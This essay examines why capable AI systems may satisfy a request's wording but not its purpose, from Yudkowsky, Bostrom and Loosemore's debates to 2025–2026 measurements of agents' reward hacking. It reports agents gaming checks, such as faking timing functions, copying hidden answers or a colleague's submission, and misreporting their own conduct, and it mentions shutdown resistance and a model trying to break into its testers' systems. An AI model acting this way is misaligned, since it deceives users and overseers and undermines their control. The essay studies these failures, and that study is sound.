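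Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought this would end in disaster. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quotes his objection that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a machine's goal just as well. In a book chapter circulated as a draft in 2006 and published in 2008, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with microscopic smiley faces that fill the galaxy. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the example contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley face from a human one.

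The cognitive scientist Richard Loosemore made a similar complaint about what he called the "dumb superintelligence". He mainly criticised a 2012 remark by the psychologist Gary Marcus that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put us all on a dopamine drip. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore calls this machine the Maverick Nanny. He argues that most of us would think a person insane for proposing to make humanity happy by forcibly rewiring everybody's brain, and he sees no reason to call the same proposal superintelligent when it comes from a machine.

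The psychologist Steven Pinker brought the argument to a wider public in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He treats the ability to work out what a speaker intends as part of intelligence, not as a separate feature that engineers might forget to add. By that definition, a machine that could rewire brains but misunderstood an ordinary sentence would hardly count as intelligent.

The first premise is nearly true by Pinker's definition, but that definition doesn't support the second. A con man, for example, has to understand what his victims want, and he uses that understanding to rob them.

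### What a smile detector learns

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about the smiley faces by email in June 2006, under the subject line *Two draft papers*. Hibbard wrote that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would not be fooled. Yudkowsky (2006) answered that Hibbard was imagining a machine that reads its own code and rejects it if the results look wrong. In his view the machine is the code, so it has no separate standard for judging a reward for smiley faces to be a mistake.

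In a later email, Yudkowsky (2006) distinguished between telling two things apart and classifying them the way someone wants. Any computer can tell a smile from a smiley face because the images have different pixels. Whether it classifies both as examples of happiness depends on the rule it has learned.

He gave an example in which a trainer labels three pictures of smiles as positive and 12 pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car as negative. The machine is then given 18 new items, including two smiles and three smiley faces. A rule that accepts only real smiles fits all 15 training pictures, but so does a rule that also accepts smiley faces. Each new item could be labelled positive or negative, so 2¹⁸ = 262,144 labellings are consistent with the training. The learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules to others, determines which labelling it produces. More computing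 power doesn't make that bias match what the trainer intended.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story that he says may not be true. Researchers trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

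Hibbard (2006) replied that people largely agree on what counts as a human being, and that a sufficiently intelligent learner will share this consensus if it is rewarded for agreeing with people. He also no longer wanted engineers to fix the machine's idea of happiness in advance, and thought it should keep learning from people.

Later developments favour Hibbard on what a machine can learn. Image classifiers and language models have learned many human categories from examples, without written definitions, and their inductive bias has evidently been good enough for ordinary cases. They go wrong on cases that somebody has searched for, such as adversarial images. A superintelligence that tried to maximise the reading from its happiness detector would be conducting such a search.

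Yudkowsky also argued that even a perfect smile detector would not be enough. While the machine was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work well. Once it was powerful, it could fix people's faces in permanent smiles, which the detector would correctly report as smiles. He thought Hibbard's later proposal had a similar weakness, because a machine rewarded by expressions of agreement could manufacture those instead. In both cases the machine recognises everything correctly, and the harm comes from its goal.

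### The mother in the burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky tells a story about a man in a wheelchair whose mother is trapped in a burning building. He owns a device called an Outcome Pump, which resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so he shows it a photograph of his mother and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

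If the son forbids explosions, in the next version his mother falls from a second-floor window and breaks her neck. He also wants her to be free of burns and terror. He would accept some losses to save her, such as the death of the family dog, but not others. He can't list all these preferences in advance. A human rescuer doesn't need a list, because he shares most of the son's preferences and would never think of blowing up the house. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

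The essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, roughly the length of their shortest complete description. Yudkowsky thinks this complexity matters for what someone would have to get a superintelligence to want, not for what it could understand or predict. Some readers have taken the story as a prediction that AI systems would fail to understand what people value. In a note added in May 2024, he calls this a misrepresentation and points out that the device isn't an AI.

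The text of the story supports his note, but this also means that the story can't refute the second premise by itself. Nothing in the story understands the son's request, so it gives no example of a system that understands a request and disregards it. The story does show that a powerful search for the best score on some measure will sacrifice whatever the measure omits. Challenging the sceptics' argument requires a system that understands the request perfectly well and still chooses by the measure.

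### From words to an objective in code

Such a system is easy to describe. Suppose a program predicts the outcome of each action open to it and picks

a* = the action a with the highest expected value of U(outcome of a)

where U, often called a utility function, gives every outcome a score. In the son's case, U is his mother's distance from the centre of the building. The distances below are invented.

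| Plan | Her distance, and so the score | What the program predicts about the son |
|---|---|---|
| A firefighter leads her out | 30 m | He will be relieved |
| The gas main explodes | 90 m | He will be horrified |

A program that understands people perfectly fills in the last column correctly but still chooses the explosion, because U depends only on the distance. Knowing about the son helps it predict what will happen, including how he might try to stop it, but doesn't change the score of any outcome, so the second premise is false of such a program.

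It is true of a different program, one whose U is highest when it does what the speaker meant. That program uses a spoken request as information about what will score well, so the better it understands the request, the better it serves the speaker.

The dispute therefore depends on how a system gets its goals. An instruction in words goes to a system that already has some disposition towards the speaker, as when the son shouts to a firefighter, whereas an objective in code is itself the system's disposition. The sceptics mostly imagine the first situation, in which failing to do as asked looks like failing to understand, while Yudkowsky and his colleagues were mostly writing about the second. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that no programming language has a built-in term for happiness. A programmer who wants a machine to promote happiness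 has to define it through mathematical operations and locations in memory, and will probably get it wrong.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", that the obvious remedy, programming the machine to do what we mean, would require somebody to put "what we mean" into code. They would have to do so in an early version of the machine that isn't yet clever enough to work out what the phrase refers to. A later, superintelligent version could explain the programmer's mistake in detail, but it would have no reason to correct it, because correcting it would score badly on the goal it already has.

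Bostrom called the resulting failures perverse instantiations, which are ways of achieving a goal that meet its stated criteria but violate the intentions of the people who set it. If the goal is to make us smile, the machine paralyses our facial muscles in a grin. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they make happiness the goal, it puts electrodes in our pleasure centres. Bostrom anticipated the sceptics' objection that a superintelligence must know we didn't mean this. He replied that it may well know, but its goal is to make us happy, not to do what the programmers meant. It would care about their intentions only as a means to that goal, perhaps so that it could look obedient until nobody could switch it off.

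People are in a comparable position towards evolution. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, quotes a research agenda in which MIRI makes this comparison. In a loose sense, natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction. People who understand how this process shaped their desires still have those desires, and they do not give up contraceptives.

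A superintelligence that behaved in this way would fail by taking a request too literally, even though it knew what was meant. Some present-day agents have said they did the same after meeting only the wording of a task. The sceptics are therefore probably right that a plain request would not confuse a superintelligence, but understanding the request would not make it safe.

### Would such a machine be too unreasonable to become powerful?

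Loosemore knew this answer and thought it made things worse. He argues that an intelligent machine would know how its own reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts are imprecise, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short. When it announces the dopamine plan, its programmers tell it that the plan results from a design error. To carry on anyway, it would have to treat its own conclusions as beyond question, which he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He adds that a machine that did this once had probably been doing it all along, and would never have become superintelligent.

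The machine might believe that the drip gives the highest score on its measure of pleasure, and it might also believe that the drip is what the programmers wanted. The programmers' protest is overwhelming evidence against the second belief but hardly bears on the first. A machine that chooses by its measure can agree that the programmers made a mistake, give up the second belief, and go ahead with the drip without ignoring any evidence or contradicting itself. It also needn't think itself infallible, since it can check its calculations of pleasure as often as it likes and still find that the drip scores highest.

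Loosemore's reasoning holds for a machine whose task is to find out what its programmers want. If it dismissed their protests, it would be failing at that task, and we would expect it to fail at others. But his own example shows that the argument depends on the machine's goal. A robot sent to pick strawberries decides to use a flamethrower, although it can predict that only charred remains will reach the kitchen. If its goal is to deliver strawberries, the plan fails, and a robot that plans so badly is no threat to anyone. But the plan would succeed if its programmers had carelessly coded the goal as a garden with no strawberries left on the plants.

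The claim that gross errors in one area must spread everywhere is also empirically doubtful. Training made KataGo superhuman at Go but left it with a blind spot that amateurs could exploit. Go is a narrow field, though, and a system that set out to outwit people would need to understand them. A blind spot in that understanding would give people a chance to stop it. Loosemore's point is therefore stronger for the ability to outwit people than for intelligence in general.

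Loosemore is more persuasive about design. Yudkowsky had considered code that makes a machine check its plans with its programmers, and worried that a machine told to maximise their satisfaction might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore asked why it would do this without first asking their permission. Rewiring is an excellent way to maximise approval, but if the machine must get approval before every action, it needs approval for the rewiring too, and the programmers will refuse. The second design is clearly better, though its builders would still have to decide what counts as an action, and whether approval counts when the machine has described its plan misleadingly.

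Loosemore also thought that the frightening stories assumed one particular kind of AI, which uses explicit logic to pursue an explicitly stated goal. He preferred systems in which huge numbers of simple parts adjust to one another under many weak constraints, so that no single badly worded goal could control the whole system. He noted that about seven billion humans already work this way, while the other kind of system has no working examples. Language models are closer to his preferred design than to the one he criticised, since they don't work from a goal that someone has written down as a formula. He expected such systems to be flexible and not brittle, but the evidence from current models is against him on brittleness.

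### What language models changed

Bostrom and Bensinger wrote before any computer could hold an ordinary conversation. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. It could hold such a conversation, and it usually did roughly what its users had in mind. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued that year that people at MIRI should therefore revise their view of how difficult the problem was.

Barnett takes care to say that MIRI never predicted that AI would fail to understand human values. He divides the difficulty into two parts:

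- **Specification.** Somebody has to produce a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does.
- **Motivation.** Somebody has to get a powerful system to pursue what that function recommends.

He thinks MIRI used to regard both as hard, and that GPT-4 shows the first to be easier than expected. He is impressed that GPT-4 gives sensible answers when asked whether an outcome is good, and that it carries out instructions as people intend them. Knowing what people value would not be enough for the first, since a system might know and stay silent or lie. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

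Part of Barnett's evidence is a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called it "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett expects that near-future systems won't fail dramatically at tasks like this one, which seems right for a plain request to fill a container. A current assistant will also give a sensible answer if asked whether to empty a burning house by blowing it up.

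Bensinger's argument assumed that the goal had to be in place before the machine could understand it. Language models changed that order. They acquire a serviceable grasp of words such as "happiness" in the first phase of training, long before they are superintelligent, and developers can use that grasp when they shape the models' behaviour afterwards. Barnett quotes Bensinger's admission that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to use language so well so early. In 2010, Yudkowsky applauded a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

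One reply is that Barnett has the history wrong. Barnett reports that people at MIRI say they always considered motivation the hard part, and he quotes Soares as having long held that most of the problem is pointing a powerful mind at anything at all. Yudkowsky makes the related point in his 2024 note that the complexity of values bears on what a superintelligence would want. But Barnett's quotations show that MIRI also presented specification as a serious difficulty. For example, Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

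A more important reply is that such a judge can be good enough for everyday decisions but dangerous when a powerful system searches for the plan it rates highest. Suppose one plan in a million is disastrous but a language model rates it as the best possible. A planner that considers ten plans has about one chance in 100,000 of including such a plan, but one that considers a hundred million will include about a hundred and will almost certainly pick one of them, because it picks the plan with the highest rating. These figures are invented, but adversarial images show the same effect in real classifiers.

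Barnett anticipates the demand for better than human judgment. He argues that it is unreasonable and doesn't fit the earlier essays, which were about capturing an ordinary person's judgments. He describes the essay about the burning building fairly. But the practical worry remains, because a person's judgment could also go wrong if something searched through a hundred million proposals for the one most likely to win that person's approval.

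It is also unclear why language models act on what people mean. Training may have given them something like the aim of doing so, which would carry over to new situations, or habits that produce the right behaviour in situations like those in training but could fail elsewhere. Their everyday helpfulness is consistent with both explanations. What developers want can also be lost in training, much as it can when a request is turned into code, because the score that shapes a model's dispositions can differ from what they want.

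Barnett relied on general experience with GPT-4 rather than measurements. Later tests found that models usually respect an unstated purpose but miss some kinds of purpose much more often than others, and Anthropic has deliberately varied how literally its successive models follow instructions. On balance, he is right that general-purpose AI systems that people instruct in words do not normally take requests extremely literally. Nobody has been able to test whether that will still be true of systems far more capable than their users.

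### Why a literal-minded failure is not a sign of genius

The thought experiments establish that a very intelligent system could fail a simple request by taking it too literally. But basic probability theory shows that it is a mistake to treat a chatbot's silly answer as a hint of an intelligence too strange for us to follow, as people defending the answer sometimes do.

Let H be the claim that a system is highly intelligent, and let E be the observation that it failed a simple request. Bayes' rule gives

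odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

The last fraction is called the likelihood ratio. The failure is compatible with high intelligence as long as the top of the fraction is greater than zero. It is evidence of high intelligence only if the ratio is greater than one, meaning that highly intelligent systems are *more* likely than others to fail this way.

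The table starts from even odds, a 50% probability that the system is highly intelligent, and uses invented likelihoods.

| Kind of failure | P(E if H is true) | P(E if H is false) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less common in able systems | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Equally common in both | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 50% |
| More common in able systems | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 75% |

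Most failures on easy requests presumably belong in the first row, because being able to do easy things is part of what people mean by ability. The second row may fit the car-wash question better, at least among the models that Wunderlich tested, since neither size nor age predicted which of them got it right. A failure can also belong in the third row. Claude Sonnet 4 failed a programming task because it skipped two network addresses that experienced programmers know to be reserved, a mistake that a beginner could hardly have made. Putting a failure in that row requires naming the knowledge that caused it, which in this case is that the two addresses are reserved.

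A failure can also be good evidence of an unusual reading without being evidence of intelligence, as with the system that always gave 3 April for the library book. If a stable misreading would produce that pattern 90% of the time and random slips in counting would produce it 1% of the time, the pattern favours the misreading by 90 to 1. But it is almost no evidence of how intelligent the system is, because a very simple program could read dates in the American order.

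The same arithmetic limits what sceptics can infer from a silly answer. If other evidence already makes it 99% probable that a system is highly intelligent, a failure like the one in the first row lowers that probability only to about 96%. KataGo's record in ordinary games is such evidence. The machines in the thought experiments have no such record and are intelligent only because Yudkowsky and Bostrom stipulated it, so a similar mistake by a chatbot doesn't show that it is intelligent too.

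## Agents that meet the wording of a task but not its purpose

Companies already use language models as agents, which can identify what a user meant and still do something else. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment service. Software called a harness carries out each action the model writes, adds the result to the model's input, and prompts the model for the next action. This loop can run for hours.

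A user can ignore silly advice about a car wash, but an agent acts before anybody has read its answer, and some actions can't be undone. An agent also has far more chances to go wrong. If a user tells it at the start not to touch the customer database, it has to follow that instruction at every step. Rare slips add up, as they do with the moves in the Tower of Hanoi. If the slips are independent, an agent that obeys at 99.9% of steps has a 61% chance of getting through 500 steps without a breach.

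Tools also give a model more ways to finish a task. Schneier and Raghavan describe how the AI researcher Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to track down a stray scroll bar in a web app. The model found the bug, but to do so it opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool, built a page that reproduced the bug and started a local web server to collect measurements, none of which Willison had asked for. An agent can use the same resourcefulness to pass a check without doing the work.

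### Specification gaming and misreading

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as specification gaming if it scores highly on the task's evaluation but the model's developers or users did not intend it. Researchers often call this reward hacking, especially when a model learns it during training.

In one test, an agent has to complete a set of tasks, each described in its own text file, and save the answers. One file should contain an article to summarise, but it is empty. The agent also learns that a program will check only loosely that every task has an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed that the article was missing, read the checking program, and made up a summary.

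The definition of specification gaming covers what an agent did and how it scored, but not what it understood, so some misreadings meet it too. An agent that sincerely thought the task was to "put something in every field" would have invented the same summary. One way to tell the two apart is to ask the system what the user wanted. If it can say that the user wanted a summary of a real article, and would rather hear that the file is empty than receive an invented summary, the failure is specification gaming. If it says that any text in the right format would do, it misread the task. Stating the purpose more clearly should correct a misreading, but it may do little for an agent that already knew the purpose, much like the genie Bensinger described, which knows what we mean but doesn't care.

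The same action can be gaming in one setting and good work in another. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, points out that newer versions of the software used in SWE-bench Verified already contain fixes for the benchmark's bugs. An agent can look up a fix and copy it. That would satisfy a programmer who only wants the bug fixed, but it wouldn't show a tester whether the agent can fix bugs itself.

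### How often agents do it

METR found reward hacking in about 1–2% of its tests of OpenAI's o3 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. In one task, o3 had to make a program run faster, and it replaced the timing functions so that they always reported very short durations. In another, it found the correct answers in the testing program's memory and returned them as its own. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that METR later found reward hacking in 18 of 789 attempts by GPT-5, or 2.3%.

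Newer models have produced higher figures in other tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks models to break into a simulated computer network and find a hidden string of characters, within stated rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists how often five models broke those rules: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* treats the institute's results as lower bounds, because the model that screened the runs may have missed some cases. The institute found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated.

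The highest cheating rates come from tests designed to tempt agents. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents difficult assignments in ten categories. In every category except one on flattering the user's opinions, the workspace contained a clue that led to a forbidden shortcut. For example, an agent must work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. Noticing the clue doesn't count as cheating, but opening the file does. Overall rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a similar gap in tests by the security company Gray Swan, with 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

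METR and AISI counted cheating in tests of ability, while Phan and colleagues planted an opportunity to cheat in nearly every task, so we can't infer that cheating rose from 2% to 78% in a year. A better comparison is the one Phan and colleagues made on matched tasks, where the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than three newer models. The older models found fewer of the clues, perhaps only because they were worse at searching, but they also cheated less often when they found one.

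Training is a likely cause. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models, each consisting of a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In every pair, the later model gamed its tasks more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% for coding tasks and 43% for others, and coding problems were a large part of the training. Some of the difference comes from ability, since the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on a task to game it.

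### Did the agents know what the user wanted?

In Phan and colleagues' clearest example, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein that binds to a given target, so that a manager could assess the model's ability. After the checking tool rejected seven designs, the model looked for a colleague's submission. According to a summary of its reasoning, using someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities, so it should not look at or copy the file, but its next action was to open it.

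This is about the strongest evidence of knowledge we can get, because the model stated the purpose of the exercise before it acted and without being asked. But Phan and colleagues picked out a striking example. When they compared harnesses, Claude Opus 5 cheated on 25% of the protein tasks in its own company's harness and 15% in a general-purpose one, and we can't assume that it wrote something similar each time.

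*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on building programs that predict values from tables of data. In one task, the records come in groups, as if each group came from one user or device. An agent can learn the general relationship between the measurements and the value to be predicted, or it can look up the average for each group. The lookup scores very well on the public test, which contains the same groups, but fails on a hidden test with new ones. Across three tasks, two AI judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking.

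A third judge then read the runs that both of the others had classified this way. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of what they were doing in at least 88% of these runs. But "awareness" here includes naming the shortcut, and DeepSeek V4 Pro presented it as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its cases. An agent that does this has shown that it knows how the shortcut works, but not that it knows the user would object. In half of the runs, the agents were instructed only to get a high public score. If the user's future data will come from the same devices, looking up each device's average is a good method.

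In the other half, Prasad and colleagues added a rule warning against such shortcuts. As in the clarification test, an agent that had misread the task should then stop taking them.

| Agent | Reward hacking, score only (%) | With the rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
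| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| All seven | 60.2 | 54.0 |

The rule lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 points, or about a tenth. If the agents understood the rule, misreading can explain roughly that share of the original cases at most, because some agents may have known all along and stopped only when the user spelled out the prohibition. For GPT-5.4 the limit is much higher, at nearly 40%. An agent might also have accepted the rule and failed to see that its own method broke it, which would be an execution error. (Kimi's low figures are partly due to the many runs in which it logged no experiments at all.)

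Wording had a much larger effect on a chess task. Phan and colleagues took a prompt that asked agents to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms" and changed one sentence so that the agents had to show their "chess ability with other players". Cheating fell sharply. Someone told to beat the best algorithms might reasonably think using a chess program was allowed, so some of the original cheating was probably a response to an unclear request. The new sentence may also have made the task sound less hopeless, which would reduce the temptation to cheat. Researchers likewise disagree over whether agents that kept working despite a shutdown instruction were following ambiguous orders. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) found that clarity mattered but that even an explicit instruction did not always work.

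### Asking a model about its own conduct

The test of asking a system what the user wanted may not reveal anything about what guided its actions, and AISI's results give good reason to doubt that it does. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the action but said it was permitted. AISI says this may reflect a genuine misunderstanding, in which case some of what it counts as cheating was a misreading of the rules. It could also be an excuse that the model produced afterwards.

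An admission is also hard to interpret, because a question such as "Did you do anything suspicious?" suggests that something was wrong, just as asking how the car will get washed suggests that walking was a mistake. The model can then judge the record of its actions as an outsider would. Its admission shows that it can recognise a breach in a transcript, but not that it recognised the breach at the time.

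The objection is strongest against asking a model why it acted, because the answer may be a plausible story unconnected to the computation that produced the action. It is weaker against asking what the user wanted, because the experimenter can check the answer with the user. Asking a fresh copy of the model, before it has done anything, also avoids the hint and leaves the model nothing to excuse. For example, the experimenter could describe the empty file and ask whether the user would prefer an invented summary or a note that the article is missing. A right answer would show that the model can work out the purpose, but not that it did so while doing the task.

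Written reasoning comes closer to the moment of action, but it is often missing. AISI found that models frequently cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and that some considered whether an action was cheating and then went ahead. METR (2025) reports more encouraging results for complicated cases. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use. These findings are compatible because a simple action, such as opening a file, doesn't require written reasoning.

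*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that a model that cheats once in a series of games almost always cheats again, and treats this as a sign of deliberate exploitation. Repetition rules out an accidental slip, but a stable misreading would repeat too, as with the system that gave 3 April for the library book every time. The same paper has better evidence in reasoning traces where models state the rules of the game, dismiss the legitimate moves and then cheat.

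A single answer from a model is not enough to establish what guided it. There is good evidence of specification gaming when a fresh copy of the model can state the task's purpose, the behaviour continues despite an explicit rule against it, and any reasoning the model gives mentions the conflict between the task's wording and its purpose. If only one of these holds, the model may have misread the task or simply made a mistake.

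### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

Specification gaming also affects how capable a system appears. When METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways.

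| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The way a tester scores cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times, solves it honestly three times, cheats three times and fails four times. If the tester counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 30%, and 20 hours lies beyond the model's horizon. If the tester counts it as success, the rate is 60%, and 20 hours lies within the horizon. Excluding the cheating attempts gives three successes in seven, or 43%. METR has few long tasks, so changing the score on some of them can move the whole curve. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the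 most informative long tasks.

Each of these figures is an imperfect measure of the model's ability. The 11.3-hour estimate comes closest to what a user wants to know, which is how long a task the model can complete in an acceptable way. It may underestimate the model's competence, because the model might have been able to solve some tasks honestly where it took a shortcut instead. The estimate of over 270 hours includes credit for work the model didn't do, although finding hidden source code is also a skill, and one that worries security researchers. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

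METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says their review did not change its conclusions. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the gap between 11 and 270 hours may come from the instructions.

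### When the instruction is no longer in the text

Some failures that look like disobedience could have a mechanical cause. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks many harnesses replace the older part of the conversation with a summary. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy her inbox, and tells it to suggest deletions but wait for her approval. Several hundred emails later, the harness writes a summary that mentions the tidying but leaves out the instruction to wait. The model then starts deleting emails because that instruction is no longer in the text it is processing.

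The fault lies in the software that shortened the text and left out the user's rule. The user's instruction was clear, and the model neither misread nor gamed the rule, because the summary it received didn't contain it. A more intelligent model given the same summary might well do the same.

Asking the agent afterwards would be especially misleading here. If the user pastes in her original message and asks whether the agent broke her rule, the model will probably agree and apologise for ignoring her, which looks like an admission that it knowingly disobeyed. To find the cause, an investigator needs the exact text the model received just before the first deletion. If that text includes the rule, the other explanations remain open.

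A harness can guard against this by repeating standing instructions after each summary. A stronger protection is to block the delete command until the user presses a button, which also stops an agent that still has the rule in its context but breaks it.

### The Genie coefficient

Schneier and Raghavan want a standard measure of how far what an agent does departs from what its user meant. They call it the Genie coefficient, a pun on the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality. It would cover two kinds of behaviour, which they name after figures from legend.

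A Dionysus genie, named after the god who gave King Midas his golden touch, is an agent that grants the user's literal wish rather than the intended one. Asked to deal with spam calls, it might have the user's phone number changed. A golem genie does what the user wanted but harms others in the process. It is named after the clay giant of Prague, which went to unreasonable lengths to protect its community. Asked for a concert ticket, it might pose as millions of buyers and crowd out everyone else. An agent can show both kinds of behaviour in a single failed task.

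Their standard, borrowed from the law, is what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. They would like it to decide responsibility too. Users would answer for what they plainly intended, and the AI would be misbehaving if it went against the request's reasonable meaning. One reader commented on the essay that people who choose to use a tool known to be unreliable should bear the consequences. The proposal also leaves open who would pay. An AI system has no money, and the developer, the harness maker and the user's employer could each blame the others.

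Schneier and Raghavan propose a benchmark in which each task contains a tempting shortcut or misreading, and the same request appears in several contexts that call for different actions. Like the paired questions about the couch and the lamp, the varied contexts would expose an agent that is merely cautious. Agents would work with real tools in a walled-off copy of a real system. Each model would run in several harnesses, because the harness determines which tools the model has and how freely it can act. Phan and colleagues' results support using several harnesses, since Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases in its own company's harness and in 96.6% in a general-purpose one.

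Schneier and Raghavan also want some tasks that can't be done honestly. Phan and colleagues avoided obviously impossible tasks because an agent may conclude that the assignment is broken and try to repair it, which isn't clearly cheating. Impossible tasks can also be a security risk. AISI once misconfigured a task so that no model could solve it, and in response one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt failed, but it shows that walling off a test is hard.

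Scoring would be harder than building the tasks. Human judges would have to decide what a reasonable person would accept, and they will disagree on some requests. Researchers could drop those requests, as Li and colleagues did with their paired questions, but then the benchmark would leave out the unclear instructions that cause much of the trouble in practice. Schneier and Raghavan would also weight each failure by the harm it would cause. Suppose one agent writes an unwanted draft email in one of every ten tasks, and another deletes a customer database in one of every thousand. The second agent is worse if losing a database does more than 100 times the harm of an unwanted draft, which seems obvious for a hospital but less so for a hobbyist with a backup.

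Schneier and Raghavan want scores to reflect an agent's worst behaviour, so the result depends on how many times the tester runs the agent. An agent with a 1% chance of a disastrous action on each run has about a 10% chance of taking one in ten runs and a 95% chance in 300. Two agents' scores are therefore comparable only if testers ran both the same number of times. An agent could also earn a perfect score by refusing every task or asking endless questions, so they would report the coefficient together with how much work the agent gets done.

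Even a well-made Genie coefficient would measure what an agent does but not why. An agent that changes the user's phone number to stop the calls may have thought she wanted that, or it may have known she didn't and done it because it was the quickest way. A company choosing between two agents may not need to know which explanation is right, but a developer trying to fix one does, because a clearer request would help only if the agent had misunderstood.

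## What "superhuman intelligence" means for an uneven system

People who agree about what caused a failure can still disagree about whether it counts against the system's intelligence. Recent results make the question pressing. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. That score is for a 43-problem set that the research organisation Epoch AI had corrected in June, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds it to 98%. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the aim. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

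OpenAI launched a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that the benchmark's organisers confirmed a score of 100%, but doesn't specify which harness produced it. The article also relays complaints that the model interrupts long tasks with strange questions and repeats steps in loops. People argue about this kind of mixture of high scores and apparent failures, but the complaints here are anecdotes, and nobody has counted how often the problems occur.

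### A single scale of intelligence

People who take the car-wash answer as proof that a model isn't intelligent usually assume that ability and difficulty lie on a single scale. On this scale, every system has one level of ability, θ, every task has one level of difficulty, d, and a system succeeds whenever θ is at least d. If that were right, a system that fails a task of difficulty 2 would have an ability below 2, so it couldn't really have solved a problem of difficulty 9. It must have memorised the answer, guessed it or had help.

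A more realistic version allows for slips:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

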